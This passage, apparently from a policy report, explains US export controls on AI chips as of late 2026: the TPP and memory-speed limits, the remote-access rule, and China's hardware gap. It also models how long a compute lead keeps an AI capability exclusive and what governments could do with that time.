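If a chip can work with numbers of different bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value calculated for any of them. The revised Jalapeño does 13,400 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 13,400 × 4, or 53,600.

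BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets limits on both TPP and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with DRAM, the usual kind of separate memory, which includes HBM. Since January 2026, BIS has considered exports to China case by case if a chip is below both 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second. It normally refuses exports of chips above either limit.

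| Chip | Trillion operations a second | TPP | DRAM speed (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | 92 (8-bit) | 736 | 34 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2,000 (4-bit) | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 2,000 (8-bit) | about 16,000 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 54,000 | 8,000 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño (revised) | 13,400 (4-bit) | 53,600 | 15,400 |
| Limit for case-by-case review | | 21,000 | 6,500 |

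Jalapeño and the B300 have nearly the same TPP, but Jalapeño reads its memory almost twice as fast. In OpenAI's test on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño generated text for a single user about four times as fast as the Nvidia system built around the B300. TPP is a poor measure of a chip designed to generate text quickly, so the limit on memory speed matters.

Low-precision chips tend to have a high TPP. A 4-bit multiplier can be a quarter of the size of an 8-bit one, so a chip built only for 4-bit inference might fit four times as many multipliers. Its TPP would then be twice as high, even if it were useless for training that needs more precise numbers.

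Chips with built-in memory are the opposite case. An inference chip that did 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second and stored all its model parameters on the chip would have a TPP of only 4,000 and a DRAM speed of zero, however fast its built-in memory was. A few hundred such chips could generate text faster than any GPU in the table. BIS has partly closed this gap by limiting the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States in January 2026, and it can still refuse a licence.

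Another condition rules out in-house chips as a side effect. The total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States, so a company that has never sold its chip may not send any to China.

### Export controls in December 2026

The United States restricts exports of memory as well as processors. In December 2024, BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including some made abroad with American technology, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). These controls matter for custom chips because a Chinese company with an excellent design still needs memory for it.

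The January 2026 policy loosened the rules for finished chips. President Trump had announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% going to the US government (Covington, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). An American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment. In May, BIS tightened other rules by clarifying that firms headquartered in China need licences even for their foreign offices (Tolomia, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, 2026).

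On 19 November BIS went further with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires licences for chips going to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computation to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, added up across linked data centres. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

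Twelve million TPP is about 750 H200s, 1,500 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, or 224 Jalapeños. The Jalapeños would fit into two racks and draw about 280 kilowatts with their host computers. A threshold based on the number of chips would have treated these groups very differently. At 40% of peak speed, any of the three groups would need a little over a year to do as many operations as GPT-4's training took, if it could train with 8-bit numbers.

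The same rule requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of resale to China. Companies headquartered in the United States need no licence if the exporter reports the shipment. An American developer that sent its own chips to its data centre in Malaysia would probably have to report them too, which would create a record of chips that never went on sale.

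BIS also regulates chip manufacturing. Its January rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The simplest way to overcome that presumption is to work for a designer that BIS has approved. The November rule removed some of the other options for designers in countries where exports need a licence. This is the control best suited to custom chips, because it applies before there is anything to sell.

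A rule that would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates is suspended until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). In November, BIS also formally cancelled its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a January 2025 rule that it had never enforced. The framework would have set up worldwide licensing of chips and controlled the parameters of some advanced models.

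### China's hardware gap

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is well behind Nvidia in both quality and quantity. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's roughly 23 million.

Huawei's newest design, the 950, shows how a shortage can make a company specialise its chips. It comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has slower, more plentiful memory and is meant for processing prompts, which depends less on memory speed. Huawei saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, which is better at generating answers.

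The size of the gap depends on the measure here too. Nvidia's B300 does almost seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic as Huawei's 950DT. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much per dollar, and the two chips are level in memory speed per dollar. On these figures alone, a company that only generates text might lose little by buying from Huawei, but it would probably lose more in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, buggy and poorly documented.

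Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are starting to train others. It is less certain whether they can train leading models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system, introduced in 2025, joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. But China doesn't have enough chips to do this on the American scale. In the survey by Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of total AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, and China had 15%.

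### Do controls lengthen a lead or speed up rivals?

Supporters of export controls point to this shortage. SMIC, the foundry that Huawei relies on, can't buy the machines that print the finest circuits, and Epoch AI expects its transistors to stay about half as dense as TSMC's until at least 2030. Memory limits Huawei even more. With only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

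*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American foreign-policy institute CFR, estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029. By Epoch AI's figures, those chips would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. CFR also claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that a hundredfold increase would take Huawei to almost four times Nvidia's 2026 output.

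Critics answer that controls create customers for Chinese chips. In one quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold no H20 chips, a weakened model designed for the Chinese market, in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia have to fix the software on domestic chips, and each fix makes those chips more attractive to the next buyer. Hugging Face suggests that the centre of AI development could eventually move to China. Chinese developers also have more reason to seek methods that need less computation, and anyone can copy those methods once they are published.

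China wanted its own chip industry before the U.S. controls began. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates China's plan for a world-leading industry to 2014, four years before the United States began strengthening its controls on advanced chips. China has also restricted purchases that the United States allows. eNCA's *US allows Nvidia to send advanced AI chips to China with restrictions* reports that in January 2026, Chinese officials told some companies they could buy H200s only in special circumstances, and were considering making them buy a share of domestic chips. This weakens the argument that selling American chips would stop China from developing its own, and makes a sale of three million H200s less likely.

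Export controls are probably lengthening the American lead in hardware for the rest of this decade, because money and demand can't quickly replace the chipmaking machines and memory that China lacks. The controls may also produce a stronger Chinese industry in the 2030s, though nobody can yet tell how much of that would have happened anyway.

The real aim of export controls is a lead in AI, and a longer lead in hardware doesn't guarantee an equally long one in AI, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, but Chinese models have averaged only seven months behind American ones. Hardware also determines how widely a country can use its models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) wrongly predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would still benefit from having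 far more chips to run its models.

### How long a capability stays exclusive

In 2017, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, identify two consequences of such falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that the same budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders can move further ahead while others catch up with what they used to have. Their model has two steps:

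performance = *A*(*H*(money))

Better hardware raises *H*, the number of operations a given amount of money buys, while better methods raise *A*, the performance a given number of operations produces. An exclusive chip raises *H* only for its owner, but everyone else still benefits from better ordinary hardware and from methods that spread.

Suppose a chip does *S* times as much training per dollar as anything its owner's rivals can buy. Their hardware improves by 32% a year and their methods sixfold, the rates used earlier. For the same money, they can match the owner's first model after

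*t* = ln *S* / ln(1.32 × 6) years

| Chip's advantage | Rivals' hardware matches the chip after | Rivals can afford an equally good model after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 2.3 years | 4 months |
| 16× | 10 years | 16 months |
| 100× | 17 years | 27 months |

A 16-fold chip advantage therefore lasts a decade, but the first capability it produces stays exclusive for only about 16 months. At the same rates, keeping that capability exclusive for ten years would require a chip about a billion times as good as rivals' chips. If methods improve fourfold a year, the 16-fold advantage keeps the capability exclusive for 20 months. The owner stays ahead by continuing to train better models. Even if it never improved its chip, after five years it would still get about four times as much computation per dollar as its rivals.

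Which period matters depends on the capability. If a model can help to make a biological weapon, the shorter period matters, because a second developer can do harm without matching the leader's newest model. The longer period matters in a contest such as financial trading, where being slightly better than everyone else is very valuable. On some tasks, the leader also runs out of room to improve. Once a program reads handwritten digits almost perfectly, more computation barely helps, and everyone else catches up.

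Pilz, Heim and Brown expect Google's and Amazon's own teams to pay less for the companies' chips than outside customers do, so custom chips may already strengthen the performance effect a little.

### What a government could do with the time

A four-month lead is long enough to test a model for dangerous abilities and warn the people who would have to deal with them. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for example, its developer could help repair the most important programs before weaker models learn to attack them. But four months leaves little time for new rules. BIS gave data centres 90 days to comply with its November rule, which is most of a four-month lead, and it had spent longer than that preparing earlier controls.

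With 16 months, a government could require developers to share their test results, and make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders. Pilz, Heim and Brown recommend measures of both kinds. The government could also pay the leading developer to build defences with its model. How well these defences work depends on whether defence is easier than attack. Defence may be easier in computer security, but in biology even a better model might not find a cure for a disease that a weaker model helped to design.

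A ten-year hardware lead is long enough to build factories and negotiate a treaty. It would not give a government ten years to prepare for each new danger, because others would keep gaining the abilities of the leader's models a year or two later. The government would have to keep renewing its defences and run them on the leader's larger supply of computation. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance can concentrate power, and a government that protected one company's chip lead for a decade would add to that risk.

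A lead can also give a developer time to pause. A developer four months ahead can pause for up to four months before its rivals catch up, and several developers can pause together for longer if they trust one another to keep to it. Pilz, Heim and Brown think an agreement to pause together is likely to work only while few developers have the dangerous capability.

A government can use this time only if it learns about the chip early enough, which is difficult if the owner uses it in secret. Sales figures arrive too late or never, but a foundry knows about a new design at tape-out. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip taped out in November 2025, seven months before the company announced it and more than a year before its planned deployment. If a rule had required foundries to report large orders for AI chips at tape-out, officials could have had most of that year to find out what the chip could do.
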